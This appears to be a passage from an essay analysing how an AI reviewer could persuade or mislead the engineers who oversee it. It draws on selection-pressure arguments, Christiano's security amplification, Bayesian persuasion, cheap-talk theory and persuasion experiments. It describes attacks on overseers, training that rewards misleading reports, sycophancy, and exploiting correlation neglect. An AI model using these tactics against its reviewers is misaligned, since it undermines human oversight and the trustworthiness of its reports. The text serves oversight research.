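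Whether video's advantage over text counts as minimal depends on the comparison. According to MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, the difference in effect between the video and the transcript was about as large as that between the transcript and no material at all. Both differences were small, but together they would mean that video had about twice the effect of text. Participants were also all shown the material, whereas outside the experiment video may reach people who would never have read the transcript.

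Video sometimes does better than text in other settings. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* reports a trial with Dutch adults in which both versions of an obesity-prevention programme reduced how much people ate, but only the video version also reduced their body mass index. Keeping people interested may matter more for long-term changes in habits like these than for a single political message.

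Voice has been studied less. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The experiment had 616 participants, including a control group who only recorded their own views. The researchers assigned the model one side or neither, but never told it to persuade. On an 11-point scale, opinions moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model took that side and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the other. With no assigned side, the model still moved opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

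The model flattered or accommodated nearly everyone. This behavior had no measurable association with how far people's opinions moved, but people who received it found the conversation more agreeable and more persuasive. An engineer may therefore misjudge how much a pleasant voice has influenced them, whether they feel won over or unmoved. The experiment had no text version, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the voice.

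Moore and colleagues tested an AI persuader in text, with 32 people, and in audio, with 24, and it beat a control conversation in both. Groups that small can show that spoken persuasion works, but not whether it works better than written persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, leave speech and face-to-face conversation to future research, but note a study in which good listening over video did not increase persuasion.

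Voice may make more difference to what people say in reply. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between students and an AI. Students who spoke used more words, repeated themselves more and covered a wider range of ideas than those who typed. *Future You* (2025) let people talk to an AI version of their older selves by text, by voice or through an animated figure. The psychological benefits were about equal, but text conversations were mostly about careers, while the spoken and animated versions drew out more about family and the meaning of people's lives. Even if voice persuades no better than text, it may lead people to reveal more that an AI could use later.

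Richer output can also help the reader. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* reports experiments in which 2,215 people distinguished real political speeches from fabricated ones more accurately with sound and pictures than with only a transcript, because they had more chances to notice something wrong. That advantage depends on the forger making mistakes, and an AI reading out a misleading review has less to get wrong. A nervous colleague's voice may reveal that he is lying, but a synthetic voice need not sound any different when the review is false.

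## Selection: how hard the AI has searched for a harmful message

Suppose a colleague picks a paragraph at random from an archive of old bug reports and shows it to the engineer. It has 50 words and carries about 300 bits, but it almost certainly won't harm her. Suppose instead that an AI can predict how she would react to each of 10<sup>30</sup> paragraphs, and sends the one most likely to make her approve an unsafe program. That paragraph may be just as short and ordinary-looking, but she has much more reason to fear it.

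The difference is how the paragraph reached her. Selection pressure measures, in bits, how strongly a person or process selected a message for its effect.

### The best of *n* drafts

In the simplest case, an AI writes *n* drafts and sends the one that scores best on some measure. This applies at most log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits of selection pressure, or 10 bits for 1,024 drafts. The AI can only send a given kind of message if at least one draft is of that kind, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the chance for a single draft.

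Suppose one in a billion of the AI's drafts would mislead the engineer into approving an unsafe program, and the AI always sends the most misleading draft it has.

| Drafts compared | Selection pressure (at most) | Chance that the chosen draft misleads her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | one in a billion |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | one in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 20 bits | one in a thousand |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 bits | 63% |
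| 10,000,000,000 | 33 bits | over 99.99% |

This is the worst case, because the AI ranks its drafts by how misleading they are. If it sent the draft with the fewest spelling mistakes, the selection would be just as strong but would have little to do with harm. A score that mostly rewards the right thing can also cause trouble. According to *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, selecting too hard for what current language models judge to be good mathematical reasoning can lower the share of reasoning that is correct. In a second set-up, the score imitated a weaker model's judgement but slightly favoured worse reasoning. Correct reasoning could then become rarer without the weaker model rating the solutions any lower. The post presents both set-ups as illustrations and cautions that picking the best of *n* doesn't capture how real training works.

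The number of drafts limits the selection pressure only if the AI writes them blindly. Someone dialing ten digits at random would need about ten billion attempts to reach a particular friend, but only one if they knew the number. An AI that understood the engineer well enough might write, at the first attempt, a message that blind drafting would take 10<sup>30</sup> attempts to produce. The company therefore can't make a capable AI safe just by limiting it to a few drafts. A narrow channel does limit the selection pressure, because an AI that must choose among 1,024 prewritten sentences can make any of them at most 1,024 times as likely as a random choice would.

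### The simplest attack on a careful reader

Christiano has asked how hard it would be, in terms of selection pressure, to find a message that turns a helpful person against the people she is helping. The question arose from iterated amplification, his plan for training AI. In this plan, a person called the overseer answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants. A new AI learns to do what they do together, and copies of it become the assistants in the next round. If a message corrupted the overseer at any stage, later systems could learn from the corrupted overseer.

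Christiano uses "attack" to mean a message or series of messages that makes its reader stop acting cooperatively, which includes being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) gives the examples of a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail and a human equivalent of the adversarial images that fool neural networks. An engineer who approves an unsafe program because she believes a false "yes" hasn't been attacked in this sense, since she is still trying to help.

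Christiano distinguishes attacks from random lapses. He imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of his copies could cope with that, because two of them would hardly ever have the urge at once. But if a clever argument persuaded one copy to sabotage the group's work, it would persuade ten copies just as well. Christiano proposes a different protection against such arguments, called security amplification.

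The proposal depends on a measure of how complex a message is. Christiano imagines that somebody asks him to pick a query at random, where a query is anything one can ask over a text channel, and that he may use any method that isn't actively evil. He might type random characters or ask about something in his own life. Half of the time, he would think of a question and then take one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. If µ(*Q*) is the probability that he ends up with the query *Q*, its complexity is

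*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

With logarithms to base 2, a query that Christiano would pick once in 1,024 times has a complexity of 10 bits. Complexity here has little to do with difficulty. "Is there a God?" is probably a simple query because people often ask it, whereas a random string of twenty letters is complex. The complexity of a source of messages, such as an AI, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which it makes any query more likely than Christiano's random choice would. If the source picks the best of *n* drafts from that random choice, the factor is at most *n*. Christiano doesn't think this is the right definition and expects somebody to find a better one.

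Let *k*<sup>A</sup> be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and *k*<sup>0</sup> the complexity of the foundational queries, which are too simple to break down. Christiano hopes that *k*<sup>A</sup> is greater than *k*<sup>0</sup>. For example, suppose the simplest attack has 60 bits and people can break every useful question into pieces of 27 bits or fewer. Then nobody has to read anything complex enough to be an attack. A message that corrupts the whole group would have to work even after the group has split it up, and would need more than 60 bits. Christiano would then build a group out of such groups, and repeat this until the simplest attack was too complex for anyone to find.

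### Breaking a question into simpler ones

Under this definition, a subquestion isn't obviously simpler than the question it comes from. Suppose each large question produces *N* subquestions. Christiano takes this route half of the time, so the probability of reaching a particular subquestion through a particular large question is 1/(2*N*) times the large question's own probability. If only one large question led to the subquestion, the subquestion could be less probable than that large question, and therefore more complex.

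A subquestion usually has many possible parents, though. "When did this happen?" comes up in asking whether an event helped to cause the Great Depression, and also in asking whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. The probabilities add up, so for a subquestion *Q*′ with parents *Q*<sub>1</sub>, *Q*<sub>2</sub> and so on,

µ(*Q*′) > Σ µ(*Q*<sub>i</sub>) / 2*N*.

The subquestion is simpler than all of its parents if none of them accounts for more than 1/(2*N*) of their total probability, where *N* is the number of subquestions per question. With 16 subquestions per question, that limit is 1/32, so a person who sees only the subquestion must be unable to tell which of at least 32 large questions it came from. The subquestion therefore has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

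Even if no piece is an attack, the group as a whole might not be cooperative. One danger is that the group itself selects for ideas that spread easily from member to member, much as a chain letter survives by getting people to copy it. Christiano thinks that applying the same protections to groups as to individuals would probably solve this.

Christiano is more worried about innocent-looking steps that add up to something harmful. A group might ask what the user wants, get a rough description of the user's values, and then ask which action is best by those values. In the discussion under Wei Dai's essay *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), he explained that the second question can lead the group to pursue the rough description as if it were exact. Even a well-meaning group needs knowledge to avoid such mistakes. Christiano would rather have it ask what to do given that the description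 is only a best guess, and stop if its reasoning ever leads to preventing the user from interfering.

### Testing for attacks

Christiano's estimates are for a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who has heard about every danger anyone can think of, so they don't apply to an ordinary reader. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 10<sup>8</sup> random queries (27 bits) contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10<sup>30</sup> (100 bits). He doesn't know where attacks would start to appear between those two numbers.

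He also considers how to test the lower number. A person who generates a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people could produce two million a year and would need 50 years to reach 10<sup>8</sup>. But Christiano suspects testers who look for dangerous queries would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. If so, ten people could do the equivalent work in three weeks to five years. He would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful overseer, and he suspects they could train the overseer to resist any they did find.

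By the same calculation, ten people would need about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> years to cover 10<sup>30</sup> queries, even with the thousandfold gain, so no test could come near the upper number. Direct tests by people also can't reach most of the range between the two numbers, so anyone who wants to rely on, say, 60 bits needs an argument instead.

A clean test at the lower number also doesn't prove that no attack exists. If one particular attack has a probability of exactly one in 10<sup>8</sup>, a random sample of 10<sup>8</sup> queries has a 37% chance of missing it, and an AI that had found the attack could still send it. To rule this out, people would have to check every permitted message.

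### An overseer who reads only a few words

Limiting what the overseer may read makes such a complete check possible in principle. Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer gets between 15 minutes and a day to look at as much of a task as she can, in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to both the original question and the assistants' answers, but she can pass other material to assistants without looking at it.

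Since the set is finite, somebody could record how the low-bandwidth overseer responds to every input in it, several times each if her responses vary, and replace her with the resulting lookup table. This table is like the engineer's table of reactions, except that it does the overseer's job. Saunders concludes that if a large number of linked lookup tables couldn't do some task, low-bandwidth overseers couldn't do it either.

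He reads Christiano's two numbers as sizes for the set of permitted inputs. Christiano introduced them slightly differently, but the two readings are related. Because probabilities can't add up to more than one, at most 2<sup>27</sup> queries can have a complexity of 27 bits or less. A set of about 10<sup>8</sup> inputs can therefore hold nearly all queries that simple. At 30 seconds each, recording a person's responses to all 10<sup>8</sup> would take about 500 person-years, which is expensive but possible for a large team.

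The inputs themselves would be tiny. Most of the equivalents below are Saunders's, and the figures for ordinary English assume one bit per character.

| | 10<sup>8</sup> inputs | 10<sup>30</sup> inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 27 | 100 |
| Arbitrary words from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 | 7 |
| Words of ordinary English | 4 | 17 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

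Saunders's own figure for ordinary English is 10 to 38 words. That implies only about 2.6 bits per word, which is below even the lower of Shannon's bounds, so the smaller numbers seem more realistic.

An ordinary AI reply is far outside this range. A 300-word reply carries about 1,800 bits, 18 times the 100 bits that Christiano considers probably unsafe, and it reaches 100 bits around its seventeenth word. This doesn't make the reply dangerous. If nothing in the AI's training or prompting selected it for its effect on the reader, it is like the paragraph from the archive. But some possible messages of this length could be attacks, so any assurance that a reply is safe has to come from knowing how the AI chose it.

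### What small pieces leave out

Working in small pieces is safer, but it loses skill. Christiano gives the example of translation, which Wei Dai suggested to him. A good translator has learned from many sentences, but she may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it. If no one may see the whole sentence, the knowledge is useless. Christiano accepts this and expects that after enough rounds, the system might know no French and be able to do little more than recommend a dictionary. He hopes that it could still learn to use outside sources, including human experts.

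When asked for details, he described how a group might work out the meaning of a sentence about a teacher's unruly pupils. The group would try each way of cutting the sentence in two and ask for the plausible meanings of each half. For each pair of meanings, it would ask what they mean together and how likely somebody would be to want to say that. Nobody would read a full meaning, and one person might see only that a noun phrase refers to {y}, where {y} stands for material that she doesn't open.

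Wei Dai had chosen that sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. Christiano thought the group might miss the second reading unless it searched a very large database or deliberately looked for similar meanings, and he noted that working through the whole tree of questions would be exponentially slow. Mistakes would also be hard to correct. A programmer debugging translation software can see that an intermediate result makes no sense, but this takes a feeling for language, which is lost when the task is split into small pieces.

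Wei Dai argues that overseers would lose the skills that make them safe, as well as the ability to translate, which might be a tolerable loss. To be helpful, people have to understand what a request means, form a picture of the user, and balance what the user asked for against what the user would want. They do much of this without being able to explain how. An overseer who sees only fragments will take requests too literally, often without noticing that they were ambiguous. If the system tries to learn these skills from people outside it, the original problem returns, because large pieces might corrupt those people and small pieces won't contain what the system needs to learn.

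Christiano replied in part that he asks for less than Wei Dai assumed. The simple core of the system must never work against its user, but it can start out clumsy and become competent over the rounds. He has also tested how much people can recover from tiny inputs. In a game he played three times, two debaters argued about what a picture showed. They supported each claim with a simpler one until they disagreed about a single pixel, which the judge could then look at. He believed the honest debater could win quite easily. Wei Dai objected that this works only where people can put the difference into words. Most of us can tell apart two similar-looking acquaintances from photographs, but we couldn't say which features we use.

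Three rounds of a game are weak evidence, and Christiano later found another problem with small steps. When people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer in which nearly every step was correct. The honest debater knew the argument had a flaw but couldn't find it. So the conclusion may be false even if no single step can corrupt the reader.

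Even if a system of small pieces worked, others might not use it. Wei Dai points out that to translate in this way, a system would first have to master linguistics, which may be harder to achieve with machine learning than translation itself. By then, unrestricted systems could be far ahead. Christiano agreed that this is a general limitation of iterated amplification. It is serious by his own standard. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes him as relatively optimistic about the approach, but also as more concerned that aligned AI be able to compete with unaligned AI than is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. The lost skills matter less to someone who would settle for an AI with very narrow abilities.

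In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky objects to the plan as a whole. He writes that Christiano's answers tend to resolve one difficulty while making others worse, and that he can see no single consistent set-up in which everything works. The size of the pieces seems to be an example, since making them smaller is safer but preserves less skill. Some intermediate size may be good enough on both counts, but nobody has shown that there is one. Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he understood that it was meant to use low-bandwidth overseers, and Wei Dai later recalled that Christiano himself was about evenly divided between low- and high-bandwidth overseers.

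### Selection without intent

Wei Dai has pointed out that training, rather than the AI itself, can select messages for their effect on the reader. Suppose a company trains its reviewing AI on whether engineers accept the AI's reports. Some versions of the AI happen to describe their checks in an order that makes engineers skip the last section. Those versions get more approvals, so training strengthens the habit. The finished AI may not know that the order matters. It could be thinking only about the code, but in a way that survived training because it exploits a flaw in how people evaluate reports.

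Looking for bad intentions in such an AI wouldn't help, because it has none. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o seems to have been a mild case of this, and experiments have found that training on human approval can make models more misleading. The selection pressure could also be large. A hundred thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can in principle supply 100 bits, although real training gets much less than a bit from most ratings and spreads it over everything the model learns.

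One response to Wei Dai is that training changes a model gradually, so people could keep the earlier versions, find the last one they could still properly check, and retrain from there. He replied that training can use far more computation than the model itself does, so it might eventually find every flaw in the evaluator. He added that future training methods might not be gradual. His first point seems hard to answer as long as the evaluator has flaws and training rewards her approval.

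Another response is to limit the selection pressure. Instead of sending the best of 1,000 drafts, an AI could send one picked at random from the best 100. AI safety researchers call a system that chooses this way a quantilizer. Picking at random from the top tenth makes any message at most about ten times as likely as it would be without selection, which is 3.3 bits. If one draft in a billion would mislead the engineer, the risk rises to no more than about one in 100 million, however the drafts are scored. But the limit applies to each message, so ten messages chosen this way could carry 33 bits in total.

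The drawback is that the engineer usually gets a worse report than the best one available, and Wei Dai has asked how to decide how much quality to give up. Christiano thought limits of this kind were tricky but might help. He also thought people would have to fix the evaluator's weaknesses anyway, because searching through many options for the highest-rated one is too useful for a competitive AI to do without. A quantilizer also can't improve on the drafts it starts from. If training has already taught the AI to write reports that exploit the engineer's habits, misleading drafts are no longer one in a billion, and picking a draft at random gives her little protection.

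## What a fully rational reader would have to fear

Economists have worked out what a persuader can do to a fully rational reader. This reader assigns a probability to everything that matters to her decision, revises it by Bayes's rule when evidence arrives, and then takes the action that looks best. No real evaluator is like this, but the comparison separates the risk that comes from an AI's control over the evidence, which even the ideal reader faces, from the added risk that comes from a real evaluator's mistakes or ignorance.

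### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Without evidence, she acquits everyone. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law makes him report the full result.

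If the prosecutor's investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less thorough investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so she puts the probability of guilt at 50% after an incriminating result, and convicts. She ends up convicting 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

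The prosecutor can't win convictions in more than 60% of cases. Under Bayes's rule, the judge's probabilities of guilt after the investigation must average 30%, the probability she started with. If she convicts only at 50% or more, the share of convictions can be at most 0.3/0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would benefit the sender more than this one.

The same limit would apply to a superintelligence facing an ideal engineer. Suppose 60% of programs are safe and she releases a program only if she is at least 95% sure it is safe. The AI can get her to release at most 63% of all programs (0.60/0.95), and about three in every hundred programs would then be unsafe but released anyway. A demanding standard of proof therefore leaves the AI little to gain, as long as the assumptions hold.

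The ideal reader does no worse on average than she would by ignoring the evidence, which is one of the two main results for evaluators. She can always disregard the evidence, so she acts on it only when that looks at least as good. The judge's verdicts are right 70% of the time with or without the investigation, but the investigation changes her errors from freeing 30 guilty defendants out of 100 to convicting 30 innocent ones.

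This result holds only if the reader starts with accurate probabilities and knows how the sender produced the evidence. The sender must also influence her only through that evidence, so Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out payments and anything else that changes what she stands to gain or lose. Even then, the guarantee covers only her average result, judged by her own standards. It does not protect the 30 innocent people in prison, and a judge who gave their interests more weight would require more than a 50% probability of guilt to convict.

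### One message for each action

The other main result is that extra bandwidth gives an AI no more influence over a fully rational reader once it can recommend each of her possible actions. Suppose an AI would send the engineer one of a thousand reports, and 400 of them would lead her to release the program. Replace those 400 with the single word "release" and the other 600 with "hold". She no longer knows which report she would have received, but releasing was her best choice after each of the 400, so it is still her best choice when she knows only that it was one of them. The same reasoning applies to "hold", so she acts exactly as before.

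The sender therefore never needs more messages than the reader has actions. If the engineer can only release or hold, one bit gives the AI all the influence it could get from a 300-word report. If she can choose any one of 10,000 lines to change, the AI may need up to 10,000 messages, or about 13 bits. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) adds that the number of possible states of the world is also a limit, so the sender needs no more messages than the smaller of the two numbers. Bandwidth beyond that gives an AI no more influence over a fully rational reader.

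By the same argument, the longer report wouldn't help the ideal reader either, because the verdict already contains everything that would affect her decision. A real engineer wants reasons because she doesn't know how the AI reached its verdict.

### When the sender can say anything

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can choose a weak investigation but can't lie about the result. They argue that this assumption is a fair approximation in some settings. For example, the main medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. An AI that writes a software review is usually under no such constraint. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it, it binds nobody and nobody can verify it.

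In Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, the founding paper on the subject, a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the reader's reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in one of the proofs and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

Suppose the engineer must decide what share of hospitals should get the new program first. Only the AI knows the right share. Before it reports, the engineer considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. The engineer wants to choose the right share, while the AI wants one ten percentage points higher, which is a bias of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of them, the loss is the square of the distance between the chosen share and the share they want.

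If she believed the AI's exact figures, it would add ten points to each. If she subtracted ten points to compensate, it would add twenty. No exact figure is credible, but a vaguer message can be. Suppose the AI reports only whether the right share is below or above 30%. She then picks the middle of the reported range, which is 15% or 65%. If the right share is exactly 30%, the AI wants her to pick 40%, which is equally far from both. If the right share is below 30%, the AI prefers 15%, and if it is above 30%, the AI prefers 65%, so it has no reason to lie.

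The 100-point scale has no room for a third message. At each boundary, the share the AI wants is ten points above the boundary, and it must lie halfway between the engineer's two possible choices. Each range is therefore 40 points wider than the one below it, so three ranges would take up more than 0 + 40 + 80 = 120 points.

So the AI can convey only two distinct messages, even if it writes 300 words. These still reduce the engineer's average squared error by 63%. With a bias of five points, the AI can convey three messages, and with a bias of one point, seven. At 25 points or more, only one message is left, so it conveys nothing. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, if the two sides' interests are directly opposed, every equilibrium leaves them as well off as if the sender had talked nonsense. There is also always an equilibrium in which the reader ignores whatever the sender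 says.

Two-way conversation can convey more information than a single message. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that long exchanges can improve the outcome for biases between 12.5 and about 35 points, including some at which a single message conveys nothing. For smaller biases, two rounds are enough. In this model, a more informative exchange benefits both sides, so an ideal reader has no reason to fear a longer conversation.

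### Channels with too few messages

Extra bandwidth helps the persuader, even against an ideal reader, when there are fewer possible messages than the reader has useful actions. Suppose a program has a flaw and exactly one of ten equally likely repairs is right. The engineer applies a repair only if she is at least 80% sure of it, and otherwise holds the program back. The AI's objective is met if she applies any repair, right or wrong.

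Aybas and Turkel's solution for games of this kind gives the best result the AI can achieve. With two messages, it can get her to apply a repair 12.5% of the time. Each further message adds 12.5 percentage points, up to 75% with seven messages. The eighth raises the figure to 100%, because the AI no longer needs a message that leads her to hold the program back. Eight messages take three bits, so bandwidth beyond three bits gives the AI no more influence in this example.

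They also prove a general limit for persuasion problems. If a sender has *k* messages, one more can raise the sender's payoff by at most 2/(*k* − 1) times its current value. A third message can therefore at most triple the payoff, while a sixth can raise it by at most 50% and a 102nd by at most 2%.

Limiting the number of messages is less effective when an AI handles many decisions at once. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) describes a firm that wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Half of the projects are good. A good project earns the investors 1 and a bad one loses them 7, so they approve a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure that it is good. If the firm can send a two-valued message about every project, it gets 57% approved.

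Suppose the firm can send only half as many messages as there are projects. If it uses them on half of the projects, it gets 29% of all projects approved. If it sends one message about each pair of projects, it gets 33%. If there are many projects and each message depends on all of them together, it can get close to 52%. In that case, halving the bandwidth lowers the firm's approval rate by only about five percentage points.

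Le Treust and Tomala prove a limit on Shannon information, and even the firm's best unrestricted strategy conveys only about 0.69 bits per project. The loss is small because half a bit is most of what the firm needs. For an AI that reviews many programs, this suggests that a tight limit on bits works better if a separate copy reviews each program, so that no message can depend on several of them.

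### Readers who misjudge evidence

Real people don't follow Bayes's rule exactly, but their departures from it don't always help a persuader. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) extends the prosecutor example to judges who react too little or too much to evidence. The table shows the results when the prosecutor knows how the judge reacts and designs the best single investigation for her. One judge shifts her belief half as far as Bayes's rule requires, and another shifts hers 1.5 times as far.

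| Judge | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores all evidence | 0% | 70% |
| Underreacts | 43% | 87% |
| Follows Bayes's rule | 60% | 70% |
| Overreacts | 69% | 61% |

In this example, underreacting to evidence protects the reader. The judge who underreacts gets the most verdicts right, because the prosecutor has to bring her better evidence. The judge who overreacts would get more verdicts right if she ignored the investigation.

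De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, examine a large class of such mistakes. A persuader does best with a gullible reader who adopts any belief the persuader suggests, and worst with one who never changes her mind. Between these extremes, they show that for nearly all the updating rules in their class, neither Bayes's rule nor any of the others is easier to exploit in every situation.

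They also find that one message per action is no longer always enough. The argument for merging 400 reports into the word "release" depends on releasing still being best after the merged message if it is best after each report. A reader who misjudges probabilities may read the merged message differently and hold the program back. The persuader may then gain from having more messages than there are actions, but never from having more messages than there are states of the world.

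Splitting the same evidence into instalments makes no difference to a Bayesian, but it can matter to other readers. In Kobayashi's example, one way of splitting the investigation in two hurts the prosecutor if the judge underreacts and helps him if she overreacts. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, find that a persuader can often gain from sending evidence in sequence to a reader who underreacts. The two results are compatible because a persuader who can choose the split may find a better one than the one in Kobayashi's example.

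Extra messages are most dangerous to a reader who treats related pieces of evidence as independent, an error called correlation neglect that experiments have found in people. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) proves that a sender with enough messages can make such a reader believe almost anything.

Suppose a program is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the AI wants the engineer to be at least two-thirds sure of the wrong answer. With one test report, it can achieve this a third of the time. With three reports, each of which she knows is right two times out of three, it can achieve this half the time. When the program is safe, the AI makes all three reports favourable half the time, and otherwise makes two unfavourable and one favourable. When the program is unsafe, it does the reverse. Each report is as accurate as she thinks, but she treats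 the three as independent, so when they split two to one, she becomes two-thirds sure of the wrong answer.

With three reports the AI misleads her half of the time, with ten it can do so two-thirds of the time, and with enough reports almost always. An ideal reader who knew how the AI had combined the same three reports would never be wrong, because she would know that a unanimous result is always right and a two-to-one majority is always wrong. Levy and colleagues call the misled reader a worst case, because she notices no connection at all between the reports. How strongly real people respond to a growing number of claims has to be measured in experiments.

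### Whether the reader knows how the AI chose its evidence

Applying Bayes's rule correctly doesn't protect a reader who is wrong about how the sender selects evidence. Suppose the judge believes that the prosecutor's investigation incriminates three in every seven innocent defendants, but the prosecutor has secretly arranged for it to incriminate everyone. She puts the probability of guilt at 50% and convicts all 100 defendants. She is right about 30 of them, compared with 70 if she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone. The prosecutor needed only one bit per defendant, so even the narrowest channel can do great harm when the reader makes this kind of mistake. If the reader is ideal, the sender gains nothing from bandwidth beyond one message per action.

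The theory avoids this problem by assuming, as Kamenica (2019) writes in a review of the field, that decision-makers understand how the information arises and respond to it rationally. A person facing a superintelligence is very unlikely to meet the first condition. She would have to know how likely the AI was to send this particular report if the program were safe, and how likely if it were not. Those probabilities depend on what training has disposed the AI to do, which nobody knows, and on a search through possible messages that she can't follow.

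She could treat her ignorance as one more uncertainty. With 60% of programs safe and a 95% standard, she should release on a bare "yes" only if she thinks the AI would approve fewer than 8% of unsafe programs. If she sees even a 10% chance that the AI approves everything, she should hold the program back. This rule seems sensible, and it means an engineer who seriously doubts an AI's motives should give its unsupported approval very little weight. But she is now guaranteed to do no worse on average only if her doubts are accurate, and they may leave out strategies she has never imagined. Tadepalli, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, an essay that applies the model to persuasive AI, expects that even listing the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases.

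The ideal reader has also already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows, which no person can do. Given 10,000 lines of code, she would see at once whether they contained a security hole, without needing the AI. A real engineer consults the AI because she hasn't done that reasoning, and a clever argument can change her mind without giving her any new facts. The model of an ideal reader leaves out this kind of persuasion.

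A sender may also influence how the reader interprets the evidence. Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen study this possibility in *Strategic Interpretations*, and De Clippel and Zhang note that it can sometimes let the sender succeed completely. An AI that explains its own test results is in a similar position.

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian persuasion to language models by having the persuading model describe its own honesty as part of its pitch. A car seller might tell the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance the seller is lying. The buyer can then work out how much to trust the praise. When DeepSeek-V3.1 did this with explicit calculations, other language models accepted its proposals 98% of the time, compared with 58% for a plain pitch. When the models had to work out the probabilities and payoffs themselves, a version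 in everyday language was accepted 96% of the time, compared with 84%.

This method tells the reader how the sender selects its messages, which the theory requires the reader to know. But the sender supplies this information and chooses the percentages to be as persuasive as possible. The seller is not bound by the 80% figure, so the statement is itself cheap talk. A reader who reasons correctly from it can end up like the judge who convicted everyone.

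A reader can't protect herself just by watching for emotional appeals. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) classified the tactics of models acting as senders and found that they relied mostly on evidence, credibility and the impact of what they proposed. A fully rational reader would want evidence, but she would also need to know what the sender had left out.

The engineer can gain some of this knowledge by taking over part of the selection. She could choose the tests before the AI sees the program, draw some of them at random and require the AI to report every result, much as medical journals require researchers to register trials in advance. A machine-checked proof gives stronger assurance, because a sound checker almost never accepts a false statement, whoever wrote the proof. If she chooses and runs the tests herself, she knows how the evidence came about even if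 the AI is far more intelligent than she is, but the tests will only reveal the kinds of fault she thought to test for.

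## What persuasion experiments show about the amount of text

AI systems change real readers' minds more when they write more, and this seems to explain much of their advantage over skilled human persuaders. With a fully rational reader, by contrast, an AI gains nothing by writing more once it has one message for each of her possible actions. The main evidence from experiments comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, recording the design and main analyses before collecting data.

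### AI against expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy on scales from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for two to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. They were randomly assigned to talk to an AI or a human, without being told which. A control group talked with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The effects below are differences from this control group, in points.

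The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare the issues. The experts could also win £1,000 bonuses.

The AI systems, leading models of late 2025 and early 2026, shifted opinions by about 14 points in the first two experiments. They beat the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The canvassers' effect was 6.9 points, so the AI's was nearly twice as large. Forty-three debaters then received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

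In 71% of their conversations, the humans reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI's lead over them was again 6.0 points, so the humans' choice of style does not explain why they lost.

The set-up may have held the humans back. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They were also talking to strangers, and a friend or family doctor might do better against an AI than a debater does.

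### The AI at human speed

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested AI systems that had to write roughly as much as the debaters, at roughly the same speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
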